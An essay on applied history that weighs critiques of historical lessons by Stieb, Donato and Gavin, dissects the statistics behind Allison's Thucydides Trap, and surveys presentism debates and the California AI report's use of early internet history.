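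Linn and Donlon find a similar difference within military history. Studying a battle or campaign can teach an officer a good deal about supply and command, but lessons about strategy are ambiguous because politics and ideology matter much more. They agree with Stieb that obvious lessons seldom need history to support them, citing the advice not to fight the three foremost industrial powers. Yet Germany did that in 1941. People often accept a banal rule without noticing that it applies to them, and a detailed account of how others failed to notice might help more than the rule.

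Lessons that seem contradictory are often compatible once someone states when each applies. The advice to resist an army that crosses a border does not conflict with the advice to avoid propping up a weak government against a domestic insurgency. Kuwait in 1990 was a case of the first kind, and the ground war that followed lasted about four days. The right conditions are much easier to identify now than they were in 1990, when officials who had lived through Vietnam had some reason to fear that a short war would turn into a long one.

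Stieb may also be relying on a lesson himself. He draws a general warning to today's policymakers from episodes in Malaya, Vietnam, Kuwait and Iraq, despite their different contexts. He does not quite contradict himself, because a few failures are enough to refute anyone who thinks historical lessons are reliable, and there is experimental evidence for the psychological biases he mentions. But he chose cases in which lessons misled people, so they cannot show how often lessons mislead, or whether officials who ignored the past did any better.

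Stieb's practical advice is milder than his title suggests. If policymakers insist on lessons, he wants historians to encourage cautious, probabilistic ones that allow for differences in context. He quotes Senator J. William Fulbright, who said in 1966 that history's value lay in "general indications as to the kinds of policies that are likely to succeed", or to fail. This concession removes much of the disagreement between Stieb and the more careful applied historians.

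### Whether officials have anything better

Donato replied to Stieb three weeks later. He accepts the warning about misuse but thinks Stieb overlooks the methods applied historians have developed to prevent it. He quotes the historian Robert Crowcroft, who calls the past "our sole repository for information about what works and what does not". Donato argues that if officials gave up historical lessons, they would have nothing to put in their place, so historians should teach them to use lessons better.

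Crowcroft's claim is true in a sense that does not help Donato much. All evidence is about the past, including last week's intelligence report and this morning's opinion poll. That is a reason to use evidence, but it gives famous precedents no special standing. Stieb doesn't recommend ignoring the past. He retells the journalist James Fallows's story of seeing American officials on a plane to Iraq in 2003 reading books about the reconstruction of Germany and Japan. Stieb complains that they should have studied Iraq.

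Donato is more convincing when he relies on Neustadt and May's premise that leaders will use analogies anyway, so someone should check them. He suggests that a list of likenesses and differences between Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009 might have clarified why tactics that worked in one would work less well in the other. He also thinks the techniques would have alerted the Bush administration to Iraq's sectarian divisions in 2002. Both suggestions are plausible, but Bundy's list of differences between the French and American wars in Vietnam only made the American war look safer. The techniques are much more useful to someone who wants to find out whether an analogy holds than to someone who has already decided.

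Donato also defends historical intuition. He argues that someone who knows a lot of history can recognise more patterns, but he quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's warning that "intuition cannot be trusted in the absence of stable regularities in the environment". Donato answers that even complex environments can have some regularities, but he gives no example from foreign policy, where Stieb disputes the point. A president decides on war a few times at most, and historians may still be arguing about the results fifty years later, whereas a chess player sees thousands of positions and soon learns which moves were mistakes.

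Linn and Donlon make a more modest case for studying precedents. They think officers who know more precedents can better anticipate outcomes and avoid mistakes, and they complain that most analysts rely on a handful, chiefly the two world wars and the Gulf War of 1991. Knowing more cases should at least make officers less influenced by the most recent one, which partly answers Stieb's worry about vivid events. Linn and Donlon conclude that historical study may only help an officer make slightly fewer mistakes than the enemy, and that this is often good enough.

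Applied historians have adopted much of Stieb's vocabulary. The Hoover Institution's *History's Dead-Hand Grip*, a collection of eight essays that the historians Joseph Ledford and Daniel Sargent published in November 2026, takes its inspiration from Ernest May. In its notice for a talk on the book, the Centre for Statecraft & National Security promises guidance on using the past with attention to "context and contingency", and describes historical reasoning as either a compass or a trap.

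### Gavin's historical sensibility

Francis Gavin, a historian at Johns Hopkins University, wants to replace the search for lessons with what he calls historical sensibility. His published lecture *Thinking Historically* (2019) defines it as "a familiarity with the past and its powerful and often unpredictable rhythms", and calls it less a method than a practice. People who have it are comfortable with uncertainty and with explanations that involve several causes. They try to understand past actors on their own terms, and they distrust simple models meant to predict human behaviour. Gavin developed the idea in a 2025 book, also called *Thinking Historically*. An essay adapted from the book, *The Lost Art Of Thinking Historically*, says that history is "not a set of lessons to be applied".

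Gavin illustrates the idea with a man who stood under an open black umbrella on a sunny day in Dallas in November 1963, seconds before President Kennedy was shot. For years, conspiracy theorists took the umbrella for a signal or a disguised gun. In 1978 a warehouse worker named Louie Steven Witt told a congressional committee that he had only meant to heckle the president. The umbrella stood for Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who signed the Munich agreement, and Witt thought it would annoy the Kennedys because the president's father had been associated with appeasement. Gavin argues that people crave tidy explanations and will fit an odd fact into one well before they know enough.

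For officials, Gavin turns the sensibility into a checklist of twelve questions, which The Strategy Leader's Craft's *Francis J. Gavin's Thinking Historically and the Building Blocks of Strategy* (2026) reproduces. Several are easy to grasp from his examples:

- "How did we get here?" calls for a chronology, and the answer depends on where it starts. A history of the present that begins with the Bolshevik Revolution of 1917 will differ from one that begins with the rise of China in 1979.
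- "What else is happening?" looks sideways. While Johnson was escalating the war in Vietnam, his administration was also working with the Soviet Union to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and it did that rather well.
- "Why does this matter?" is a check on the headlines. In 1967 smallpox killed two million people, and within about a decade an international campaign had eradicated it, but American newspapers were mostly interested in Vietnam.
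- "What are the possible unexpected outcomes?" brings in cases like Eisenhower's support for dams and irrigation canals in Afghanistan in the 1950s. He wanted to help farmers, and the water later helped to create one of the world's largest opium fields.

Other questions concern unspoken assumptions, how other people understand the situation, and whether an outcome was inevitable, which guards against hindsight error. Another is whether officials are using the past correctly. On analogies, Gavin advises looking as hard for differences as for similarities, which is close to what Neustadt and May taught. The Belfer Center seems to have noticed the similarity, since it placed his book beside May's work in its newsletter.

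Questions have an advantage over lessons because they can be useful even when conditions differ. "Who will govern after the regime falls?" was worth asking in both Vietnam and Iraq, however little the two countries had in common. Asking an irrelevant question also does much less harm than following a rule that doesn't apply, which can help start a war rather than just waste an hour of an official's time.

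Gavin still draws lessons from the past. He writes that if the Bush administration had studied the history of Vietnam carefully before invading Iraq, it would have seen how hard it is to prop up a foreign-backed regime and how foolish it is to fight an insurgency against a determined population. He adds that this would have raised searching questions without giving a simple answer. But the same comparison misled opponents of the Gulf War in 1990. An official would need to know a good deal about Iraq and the aims of each war to see why the comparison was a better guide in 2003.

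Gavin, like Allison and Ferguson, cites Bernanke as a success. He says that knowledge of the Depression freed Bernanke from economic dogma so that he could experiment, rather than giving him a model to copy. Bernanke's measures were new, but he took them because central banks had failed in the 1930s. He was applying a lesson that holds under certain conditions, and it is hard to see what the word "sensibility" adds.

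In *Historia är mycket svårare än hjärnkirurgi*, a Swedish interview (Jersenius, 2026), Gavin says Americans concluded from Munich that one should never negotiate with dictators, although the United States and Britain allied with Stalin to defeat Hitler, and Washington negotiated with authoritarian governments throughout the Cold War. The lesson of history, he adds, is that it is sometimes necessary to come to terms with dictatorships. This is a lesson too, but an unusually safe one, because a single counterexample is enough to refute a rule containing the word "never", whether or not the circumstances of that counterexample recur.

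### What an official would do differently

Suppose an official in 2009 has to advise on whether to send more troops to Afghanistan, and a general recommends sending them because the surge worked in Iraq.

In Stieb's view, the official should give the surge little weight and find people who know Afghanistan. These experts could explain how the Taliban had survived since 2001 and how Afghans saw foreign armies. The official might still treat Iraq as weak evidence that such strategies can reduce violence.

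Donato would want the official to keep the comparison and test it. The staff would list similarities and differences, then ask the general what evidence would change his mind. If he answered that the plan depended on Afghan communities turning against the Taliban, as Sunni communities had turned against al-Qaeda, the government could watch for that and reconsider after a year if it had not happened.

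Gavin's official would start further back. The story might begin with the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, the Soviet invasion in 1979 or even Eisenhower's dams, and each starting point suggests a different cause of the trouble. The official would also ask what was happening in Pakistan, where the Taliban could take refuge, and what new problems success might create.

All three officials would read about Afghanistan, but none would learn from these exercises how many troops to send. The clearest practical difference is that Donato's method produces a written prediction that someone can check later. Stieb's advice mostly affects whom the government hires and what they read. Gavin's questions are the broadest but take the most time, and an official could answer all twelve without committing to anything that might prove wrong.

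### How readers have received Gavin's book

Most published responses to Gavin's book are favourable. It won the Lionel Gelber Prize, an award for books on world affairs, and the jury's citation (*Thinking Historically*, Lionel Gelber Prize, 2026) praises it for leaving readers "less sure, more empathic, and wiser". An official facing a deadline may not want to be less sure. According to *The Strategy Leader's Craft*, Gavin answers that choosing not to act also has consequences, so an official who thinks historically should accept the uncertainty and decide anyway.

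The most pointed criticism comes from an anonymous Goodreads reviewer, who finds the book too abstract and wishes it had a few real cases of policymakers using historical tools faithfully and getting better results because of them. An anonymous review carries little authority, but the complaint is fair, and it applies to Gavin's essay too. His two main examples are a disaster, which he blames on a lack of historical thinking, and a success, which he credits partly to historical thinking. He knew how both had ended when he chose them, although he warns readers against this kind of outcome bias.

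Admirers can also use his vocabulary to support an ordinary portable lesson. The Strategy Leader's Craft, by a business strategist, describes a dinner at which some executives thought that smaller companies should wait for AI to mature. The strategist answered with the story of Danaher, a small industrial group that adopted Toyota's production methods in the late 1980s and later returned more than 100,000 per cent to its shareholders. The strategist says that the example told nobody what to do, but it was plainly meant to encourage the executives to commit early. The account mentions no companies that committed early to something and failed. It does admit that knowing how Danaher turned out colours the story, and that a proper study would examine how other companies fared with the same methods.

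Knowing a lot of history does not guarantee good judgement, as Gavin himself points out. Anthony Eden took a double first at Oxford in Persian and Arabic, but as prime minister he pursued disastrous policies towards Iran and Egypt. Gaddis is a more awkward example, because he has thought about these problems as carefully as anyone. A review in Modern Age (2023) notes that he advises strategists to use history as a guide without being bound by it, and calls it strange that he largely abandoned his own principles when he had the chance to influence policy. Gaddis had used a historical parallel to support the Bush administration's doctrine of pre-emptive war, even though he defined contingencies as things that form no pattern.

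## Counting past cases: the Thucydides Trap

If a single event is weak evidence because so much of it depended on chance and circumstance, an applied historian can collect every similar event and count how they ended. Graham Allison did this for the Thucydides Trap, the best-known product of applied history. He claims that when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, the strain makes war likely, and that China and the United States are now in this position. The trap is named after the Athenian general who wrote a history of the war between Athens and Sparta that began in 431 BC. Allison and his researchers at Harvard found 16 such rivalries over the past 500 years, 12 of which ended in war.

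Presidents have taken the idea seriously. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping discussed it at a summit in 2015. *Xi Warns Trump of 'Thucydides' Trap'* (de Guzman, 2026) reports that Xi asked Donald Trump in May 2026 whether their countries could overcome it. When Xi visited Washington that September, he said they could. In *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, Wang (2026) thought this might be the most consequential sentence of the visit.

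### How Harvard built its list

According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, Allison's team began with broad histories, such as Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, and with reviews by political scientists, including one by Jack Levy. The researchers noted every contest in these works between a major rising power and a major ruling one, then compared the works with leading accounts of each case. They avoided interpretations of their own. Where historians differed significantly, they followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*, most of which Cambridge published between the late 1950s and the 1970s.

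A rivalry qualifies if power shifted rapidly between a ruling state and a rival that could displace it, either in a region such as continental Europe or in a domain such as control of the seas. The team counts the outcome as war if the fighting killed at least 1,000 people a year, a threshold it took from the Correlates of War Project, a standard conflict database.

The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* summarises all 16 cases. The four peaceful ones are Spain's challenge to Portugal in the 1490s, America's overtaking of Britain in the early twentieth century, the Cold War, and Germany's rise past Britain and France since the 1990s. The 12 wars run from the Habsburgs' struggle with France in the sixteenth century to the war between Japan and the United States in the twentieth.

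### What Thucydides wrote

Allison quotes Thucydides as writing that the rise of Athens, and Sparta's fear of it, "made war inevitable". *Thucydides and the Tragedy of Athens* (Maurer 2017) uses a translation in which the growth of Athens "terrified the Spartans and forced them into war". The Greek verb means to force or compel, so "inevitable" is a translator's choice, although a common one. The difference matters because someone under great pressure to act can still have a choice. *Thucydides' Other "Traps"* (Misenheimer 2019), a case study for the National War College in Washington, argues that the text as a whole does not support Allison's reading, since wars usually begin when leaders consider the alternatives and reject them.

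Thucydides may also have been wrong about his own war. The historian Arthur Waldron, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017), complains that Allison's index omits Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian, two leading classicists who had rejected Thucydides' explanation of the war long before. Lawrence Freedman, a professor of war studies who wrote Britain's official history of the Falklands campaign, points out in his review *Destined for War* (2017) that the power of Athens had not been growing much, and that Athens may have stumbled into war by mismanaging its alliances. Thucydides may have preferred a grander cause because it protected the reputation of his hero Pericles, who led Athens at the time.

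These are good reasons to distrust the name, but they hardly affect the count, because the war between Athens and Sparta is not one of the 16 cases. If Kagan was right, Allison loses a famous authority and his opening example, but 12 of the 16 cases still ended in war.

### Which powers were rising, and which cases are missing

The political scientist Steve Chan has written the fullest critique, in his book *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020) and a shorter essay, *Thucydides' Trap* (2019), published by RSIS, a Singapore research school. He mainly objects that Allison never gives clear criteria for a "rising" or a "ruling" state. Allison counts Britain and France as ruling powers in 2017, but not the United States when it fought in Europe in the two world wars. His list also includes Japan's 1904 war with Russia, although Chan regards both countries as rising powers at the time. The Harvard team partly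 concedes the point, saying that it used the words as historians conventionally do and that there is no agreed measure of national power.

Without a clear rule for choosing cases, it is hard to say which ones are missing. The list includes Sweden's challenge to the Habsburgs in the seventeenth century but not Prussia's challenge to Austria, which led to war in 1866. Chan also notes the absence of the Spanish-American War of 1898. He names the Crimean War as another omission, but it is on the list, as Russia against Britain and France. Among peaceful cases, Allison counts Germany's recent overtaking of Britain and France but leaves out Japan's overtaking of Britain, France and the Soviet Union, and China's overtaking of Britain, France, Russia and Japan.

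A stricter definition would leave very few cases. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is US War With China Inevitable?* counts only one transfer of leadership of the whole international system in modern history, the peaceful one from Britain to the United States. Levy, reviewing Chan's book in DiCicco, Chong and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-2* (2020), would add England's replacement of the Dutch as the leading naval and commercial power, and France's replacement of Spain as the strongest power on the European continent. Both involved wars, so a strict count could give either no wars in one case or two in three.

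The Harvard team answers the charge of selection by saying that it did not take a sample. It tried to find every case since 1500, and a researcher who has the "entire universe of cases" cannot have picked a biased part of it. That would be a good answer if the team had defined the universe without looking at the outcomes. But it found its cases in books about great-power struggles, and historians write much more about rivalries that ended in war than about those that did not. The same web page also invites readers to suggest further cases, which is hard to reconcile with a claim to have them all.

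### Old wars and old scholarship

Freedman also doubts that the older cases are relevant, because they come from times when people viewed war and power differently. One of the Harvard cases supports him. In 1493 Spain and Portugal were close to war over the lands Columbus had reached. Pope Alexander VI drew a line across the Atlantic to divide new discoveries between them, Portugal refused to accept it, and the two crowns moved the line west in the Treaty of Tordesillas the following year. The Harvard team gives several reasons for the peace, including the cost of another war, but puts most weight on the threat of excommunication, which neither Catholic monarch could risk, and no one today has comparable power over both the American and Chinese governments.

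Freedman thinks the Cold War is the most useful precedent, since nuclear weapons helped keep it from becoming open war. The dates in Harvard's list fit this view. Of the 14 rivalries that began before 1945, 12 ended in war. Neither of the two later rivalries did, and they are the only ones on the list from a world with nuclear weapons. But two cases are far too few to show that nuclear weapons or trade have ended the danger.

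Allison's most important case is Germany's challenge to Britain before 1914, which he calls the closest analogue to the present. Levy thinks he gets it wrong. Germany and Britain competed to build battleships, but the race was basically over by 1911 or 1912. Germany turned back to the European continent, and its relations with Britain improved. Russia's growth, together with its alliance with France, was what frightened German leaders in 1914. None of this was new when Allison wrote his book. Levy cites a 1973 history by Volker Berghahn for Germany's retreat from the naval race. Allison does include a few pages on Germany and Russia, but Levy thinks they look like a late addition.

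Maurer, who writes on naval history, has more sympathy for Allison's version. The German fleet alarmed Britain so much that in 1909 the public demanded a crash building programme from a Liberal government that wanted to spend the money on social reform. But he thinks Allison pays too little attention to the war on land, since it was Germany's advance through Belgium towards Paris that persuaded the Liberals to fight. The naval race may help to explain why Britain saw Germany as an enemy, but not why a war began in the summer of 1914.

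Maurer also gives a reason to doubt that reading Thucydides makes leaders careful. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow advised Kaiser Wilhelm II to avoid provoking Britain while the German fleet was still weak, comparing Germany to Athens when it had to finish its defensive walls before Sparta could stop it. The Kaiser replied that he had been using the same example for ten years.

Even with Levy's correction, 1914 still counts as a case that ended in war, because an established Germany that feared a rising Russia fits Thucydides' sentence rather well. But the correction does change what an American official might learn from the case. In Allison's version the danger lies between the two leading powers, whereas in Levy's it came through a continental rivalry and alliances, with Britain joining late.

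### What 12 out of 16 can show

Twelve wars in 16 cases is a rate of 75 per cent, but a sample this small leaves the underlying rate uncertain. The 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard measure of that uncertainty, runs from 51 to 90 per cent. The range would be this wide even if every case were fairly chosen, correctly coded and independent of the others.

Small changes to the list also move the figure:

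| Change to the list | Wars | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 16 | 75% | 51–90% |
| Recode two wars as peace | 10 of 16 | 63% | 39–82% |
| Strike out two wars | 10 of 14 | 71% | 45–88% |
| Add three peaceful transitions | 12 of 19 | 63% | 41–81% |
| Recode two wars and add three peaceful transitions | 10 of 19 | 53% | 32–73% |
| Add two omitted wars | 14 of 18 | 78% | 55–91% |

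Recoding a war as peace is a drastic step, since nobody denies that the fighting took place. A critic who thinks the world wars were not about Britain's position would more naturally exclude them, which makes little difference to the share. Adding cases is easier to justify. Japan's overtaking of Britain, France and the Soviet Union would supply the three peaceful ones, and if China's four are added as well, the share falls to 12 of 23, or 52 per cent. But adding the wars of 1866 and 1898 would raise it. Applying Harvard's own starting date of 1500 would also raise the original share, to 12 of 15, or 80 per cent, because it would exclude the case of Spain and Portugal, whose treaty dates from 1494. The critics have shown that the share depends on which cases are counted, but not that it is too high.

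A team of students and faculty at NYU tried to replicate the study in 2025 and identified 21 cases. They removed three that they attributed to religion or dynastic succession, and found that 12 of the remaining 18 (67 per cent) had ended in war. Removing such cases from Harvard's list left 14, of which 10 (71 per cent) had ended in war. The similar results are mildly reassuring, but they depend partly on the team's judgement about which cases to remove. For instance, the team kept Sweden's war against the Habsburgs on Harvard's list, even though the Swedish king raised money for it as the champion of the Protestants.

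The cases are not independent either. Francis I of France, after losing to the Habsburgs, sought an alliance with the Ottoman sultan Suleiman, so Harvard's second case helped bring about its third. The Second World War appears twice, once for Germany and once for Japan. If the 16 cases contain only as much information as 12 independent ones, the interval widens to 47 to 91 per cent.

The most serious problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that Harvard has nothing to compare its 75 per cent with. To show that a shift in power makes war more likely, one also has to know how often great powers fought without such a shift. If that figure were also 75 per cent, there would be no trap. By Harvard's own numbers, only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 in the Correlates of War data meet its criteria, so most wars have other causes, or at least other settings.

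The count also doesn't show how soon a war would come. The Ottoman case covers wars between 1526 and 1699. Any two neighbouring empires would probably fight at some point in 170 years, but a president wants to know how likely war is in the next ten years.

Political scientists have better evidence than Allison's list on whether shifts in power lead to war, and Allison makes little use of it. In 1958 A. F. K. Organski proposed "power transition theory", which holds that war becomes more likely as a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the dominant state, and his successors have tested it ever since. J. Patrick Rhamey, another reviewer in the DiCicco and colleagues roundtable, says that studies have consistently found more war between states of roughly equal power. Levy is less satisfied, because researchers still disagree about whether wars come before or after the challenger overtakes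 the dominant state, and pay too little attention to who starts them. An American president would need to know which side tends to attack first. If it is the challenger, deterrence matters most, but if the declining power tends to attack to avoid being overtaken, the president should worry that his own advisers will urge him to do so.

### Allison's replies

Allison has never said that war with China is inevitable. According to the Belfer Center's page promoting *Destined for War*, the book is meant to prevent a war, not to predict one, and it uses the four peaceful cases to show how leaders avoided war. Allison also accepts that trade and nuclear weapons make war less attractive than it was in 1914.

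Allison also concedes that his data set is too small to support laws or regularities. Hanania writes in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that Allison's book answers this and other common criticisms in an appendix called "Seven Straw Men". Allison replies "Agreed" to the criticism about the data set and explains that he only wants "to explore a phenomenon".

This is hard to reconcile with how he uses the number. In the same book he writes that "on the historical record, war is more likely than not", and the Belfer Center's page opens by calling war "the most likely outcome" and citing the 12 cases out of 16. Both are claims about a regularity. If the data cannot support one, the 75 per cent should not affect anyone's estimate of the chance of war with China.

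The 16 case studies may still be useful without the count, since even one peaceful transition shows that war is avoidable, and an official could study how Britain made room for the United States. The warning is also reasonable without the count, and would be even if the true rate of war were half of what Harvard found. Freedman suggests testing any big idea in a book by asking how much else would have to change if the author took it out. He thinks most of Allison's arguments about Taiwan, Korea and the South China Sea would hold without the trap.

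Freedman has seen Allison argue this way before. In 2004 Allison judged that, on current trends, a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was "more likely than not". No such attack happened, which does not prove him wrong, because an event with a 55 per cent chance often fails to happen, and governments did work to secure nuclear material. But it is very hard to learn from a warning that its author can count as a success whether or not the disaster happens.

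Chan's deeper worry, set out in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, is that the idea could make itself true, because alarm about a rising China can feed hostility between the two countries. This is possible, but so far leaders who mention the trap in public have mostly done so to urge each other to avoid it.

### A historian who argues from 1914

Historians such as Waldron and political scientists both criticize this kind of comparison, and both make it. The most careful criticism of Harvard's count comes from two political scientists, Chan and Levy. One of the most prominent recent arguments by analogy comes from Odd Arne Westad, a historian of the Cold War at Yale. In *The Coming Storm* (2026), he argues that the present looks a good deal like the decades before the First World War.

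Westad specialises in the Cold War, but The Globalist's *2026 Looks Awfully Like 1914* (2026) explains that he thinks it is the wrong comparison, because it was an ideological contest between two camps, while today's world has several great powers and a weaker ideological divide. He compares the present to the years before 1914 instead. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Coming Storm*, he likens China to the Germany of that period, the United States to Britain, and Russia to Austria-Hungary, a decaying empire trying to hold on. He keeps Allison's favourite pairing but adds the other powers that Levy and Freedman thought Allison had neglected.

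Westad also differs from Allison in relying on a mechanism rather than a frequency. In the years before 1914, fear of war led governments to prepare for it in ways that made it more likely. Generals planned rapid offensives while diplomats tried to deter and reassure, and railways and faster battleships shortened the time governments had to change course. Westad expects AI-driven analysis and targeting to shorten that time again. An official can check whether this mechanism applies today by finding out how quickly each side's war plans would force a decision in a crisis over Taiwan, but has nothing comparable to check in Allison's count of 12 wars in 16 rivalries.

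Reviewers disagree about whether he succeeds. Elizabeth Samet, an English professor at West Point, notes in Kritik Bakış's *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?* (2026) that the book is full of phrases like "a bit like" and "increasingly like", but she accepts them as a consequence of being scrupulous. The critic in Kritik Bakış's *Are We Back to 1914?* takes the same hedges as a sign that the analogy is muddled and barely applies. Samet has the stronger argument. Harvard's researchers faced similar doubts about likeness in every case, and a reader who sees only "war" or "no war" in the final column cannot tell how close each decision was.

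Samet also points out an inconsistency in Westad's argument. He reports that many people in the great powers expect a war, but elsewhere he says that people today, like people before 1914, think one highly unlikely. She finds the first claim more convincing. If she is right, one of the similarities he sees between today and the years before 1914 doesn't hold.

Westad does not think war was inevitable in 1914 or that it is now, so the Lowy Institute's reviewer reads the book as a warning, not a forecast. But he chose a year when the great powers went to war. With much the same alliances and fears, they had come through a crisis over Morocco in 1911 and two Balkan wars in 1912 and 1913 without fighting one another. An official using his analogy would do well to ask what was different in July 1914.

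## Presentism, and whether the internet could have been secured in the 1970s

An official who asks what was different in July 1914 already knows that a world war followed. The ministers and generals of that July did not. Historians call the failure to allow for such differences presentism, but they use the word for at least four habits, and applied history could not exist without the first one listed here:

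- Present concerns choose the question. A researcher who reads about the atomic energy plans of 1946 because she is worried about AI does this.
- The historian describes the past in concepts that people then did not have, for instance by writing about a medieval king's "foreign policy".
- The historian judges past people by present moral standards.
- The historian credits past people with knowledge or options they did not have, which is hindsight error.

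In *Historians' Fallacies*, David Hackett Fischer (1970) named hindsight error the historian's fallacy and treated it separately from presentism. One of his examples is the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. As the blog Right Attitudes (2018) summarises it, the warning signs look obvious only in hindsight, because many of them suggested to American commanders at the time that other places would be attacked. A historian who picks out only the signs that proved right makes the commanders look more negligent than they were. According to The Daily Omnivore's *Presentism* (2012), Fischer also called presentism the fallacy of *nunc pro tunc*, or "now for then", a legal term for a ruling that a court applies retroactively.

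### The quarrel among American historians

In 2002 Lynn Hunt, a historian of the French Revolution who was then president of the American Historical Association, published "Against Presentism" in the association's magazine, Perspectives on History. She complained that historians were interpreting the past in present-day terms, and that both they and their students were losing interest in anything before the twentieth century. She thought the worst result was moral complacency, in which modern readers learn that the Greeks kept slaves and that David Hume was a racist, and come away feeling superior.

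Hunt saw this happen when she taught Hegel's lectures on the philosophy of history in Los Angeles. Her students focused on his racist remarks about Africa. They soon noticed that their condescension towards him came from his own theory that people in the present always have a better chance of grasping the truth than people in the past. They also saw that later generations would have the same advantage over them. Hunt offered no solution to presentism, but she asked historians to keep "a fruitful tension between present concerns and respect for the past".

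Twenty years later another president of the association, James Sweet, returned to Hunt's complaint about presentism in a column for Perspectives on History (2022). He wrote that between 2003 and 2013 the number of history doctorates on topics after 1800 had risen by 18 per cent, while the number on earlier topics had fallen by 4 per cent. These figures support Hunt's complaint that historians were turning to more recent periods, but not her complaint that they read today's concerns into the past, since someone can study the 1950s without doing that.

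Sweet's examples are more useful. At Elmina Castle in Ghana, once one of the largest slave-trading depots in West Africa, he heard a guide give a tour designed for African Americans. Most of the captives who passed through Elmina went to Brazil and the Caribbean, and fewer than one in a hundred went to North America. The guide left out the African states that captured and sold people. Sweet also criticized Justice Samuel Alito's opinion in the 2022 Supreme Court decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. Alito wrote of "an unbroken tradition" of prohibiting abortion, and Sweet objected that he had ignored precedents that punished it only after "quickening", when the mother first feels the fetus move.

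Many historians were angry, chiefly because Sweet had also criticised the *New York Times*'s 1619 Project, a history of the United States that puts slavery at its centre. Within two days he apologised, particularly to Black colleagues. The magazine asked two critics to reply. Malcolm Foley, in *History as Love and The Presentist Trap*, was glad Sweet had opened the conversation. Priya Satia wrote in Perspectives on History (2022) that the invitation left her exhausted rather than honoured. In a letter to Perspectives on History (2022), another writer called Sweet's thoughts "simultaneously deep, partially mistaken, and risky". The writer agreed that recent work on race in the Middle Ages had a strong presentist bias, but thought the bias was not unwarranted.

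Clio and the Contemporary's *What AHA President James Sweet Got Wrong—And Right* (2022) argues that Sweet misread Hunt, taking her description of a paradox inherent in writing history as a warning about something historians could keep out. This is only half right. Hunt did write that presentism "admits of no ready solution", but she also warned that it might put historians out of business, and Sweet accepted that historical questions often come from present concerns. The two columns are closer than the reaction to Sweet's suggests.

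The most useful part of Sweet's column for applied history is his objection, near the end, to people who shape history "to justify rather than inform" a political position. An official who looks up how earlier governments handled a banking panic before choosing a policy is using history to inform the decision. If the official has already chosen a policy and sends a researcher to find a precedent, the researcher will probably find one, but it will serve only to justify the choice.

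### What applied history cannot avoid

David Armitage, who wrote *The History Manifesto* with Jo Guldi, thinks historians condemn presentism without having settled what it is. *In Defense of Presentism* (Armitage 2023) identifies at least five meanings among historians alone, and more among historians of science. Armitage defends the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce's view that all history is contemporary history, because historians always choose their questions and tools in their own time. He doesn't defend Whig history and its story of progress. Choosing questions and tools in the present need not make the answers false. A recent pandemic may make someone curious about the Black Death, and they can still count the dead correctly.

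Armitage also sees the case for using modern knowledge that past people lacked. A historian of bubonic plague has no reason to ignore what geneticists have learned from victims' remains, although nobody in the fourteenth century could have understood it. This is legitimate because it explains what happened, but it would be an error to then blame a medieval town council for failing to control bacteria.

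Applied history by definition takes its questions from the present, so Armitage's defence covers that practice. It also cannot entirely avoid modern concepts, because comparing two periods requires words that apply to both. Using such words does little harm as long as they refer to the same thing in each period. Applied historians can leave out moral judgement, since officials mostly want to know what worked.

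Hindsight error is avoidable too, but applied historians are more tempted by it than most. They usually know how a case ended before they choose it, and a lesson often takes the form "they should have done this", which assumes that the people involved could have.

Applied historians are also prone to Hunt's second kind of presentism, the drift towards recent periods. In one report, RAND, an American research institute, looked for precedents for AI governance in nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, all of which developed after the Second World War. This preference is easier to justify in applied history than in a university syllabus, because recent governments have more in common with present ones. But it also means that applied historians rely heavily on a few cases, including the internet.

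### California's missed opportunity

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, and asked three prominent academics to lead a study of what the state should do instead. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, which SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025) describes as 41 pages urging lawmakers to anticipate risks that nobody has yet conceived. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, followed in June. In both, the working group used the early internet as a case for what it calls anticipatory governance, which means acting before harms appear. The argument in the final version goes roughly like this:

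1. While the Defense Department was building the internet in the 1970s, researchers were already publishing warnings about security.
2. Policymakers had a chance to build security in while the network was small, but they only responded to individual incidents.
3. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or worm, that was meant to count the machines on the internet. It got out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day.
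4. The weaknesses outlived the worm. They became locked in as the network turned commercial, and Americans have been paying for them ever since.
5. AI is now at a similar early stage, and the opportunity to govern it may also close.

The Internet Governance Project, a group of scholars who study how the internet is run, published a review of the draft with a section headed "Really Bad History". The reviewer called the argument "anachronistic reasoning gone wild" because it projects present knowledge into the past and "assumes forms of agency that didn't exist". The reviewer pointed out that in 1975 the Internet Protocol (the rules by which different networks exchange data) was still six years away, personal computers did not exist, and the telephone system was a monopoly. Regulators would have had to secure something nobody had planned, because the project that became the internet, the reviewer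 wrote, "was never intended to become the open, global public medium it is ...".

The reviewer also doubted that control would have helped. Governments sponsored an official set of networking standards, OSI, which lost to the protocols that internet engineers had already got working. The reviewer expected that if a public authority had taken charge, telephone companies would have protected their revenue, authoritarian governments would have kept out unwanted information, and copyright owners would have restricted copying.

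The two sides agree that early choices have lasting effects. The reviewer wrote that decisions made "in utter ignorance yesterday" strongly affect what better-informed people can do now. The two sides disagree about whether anyone in the 1970s could have known enough to choose better. That depends on who knew what, what they could have done and whether it would have worked.

An opportunity existed only if all four answers are favourable. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that each answer is favourable, given that the earlier ones are, should be only 24 per cent sure that there was an opportunity.

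### What people knew about computer security

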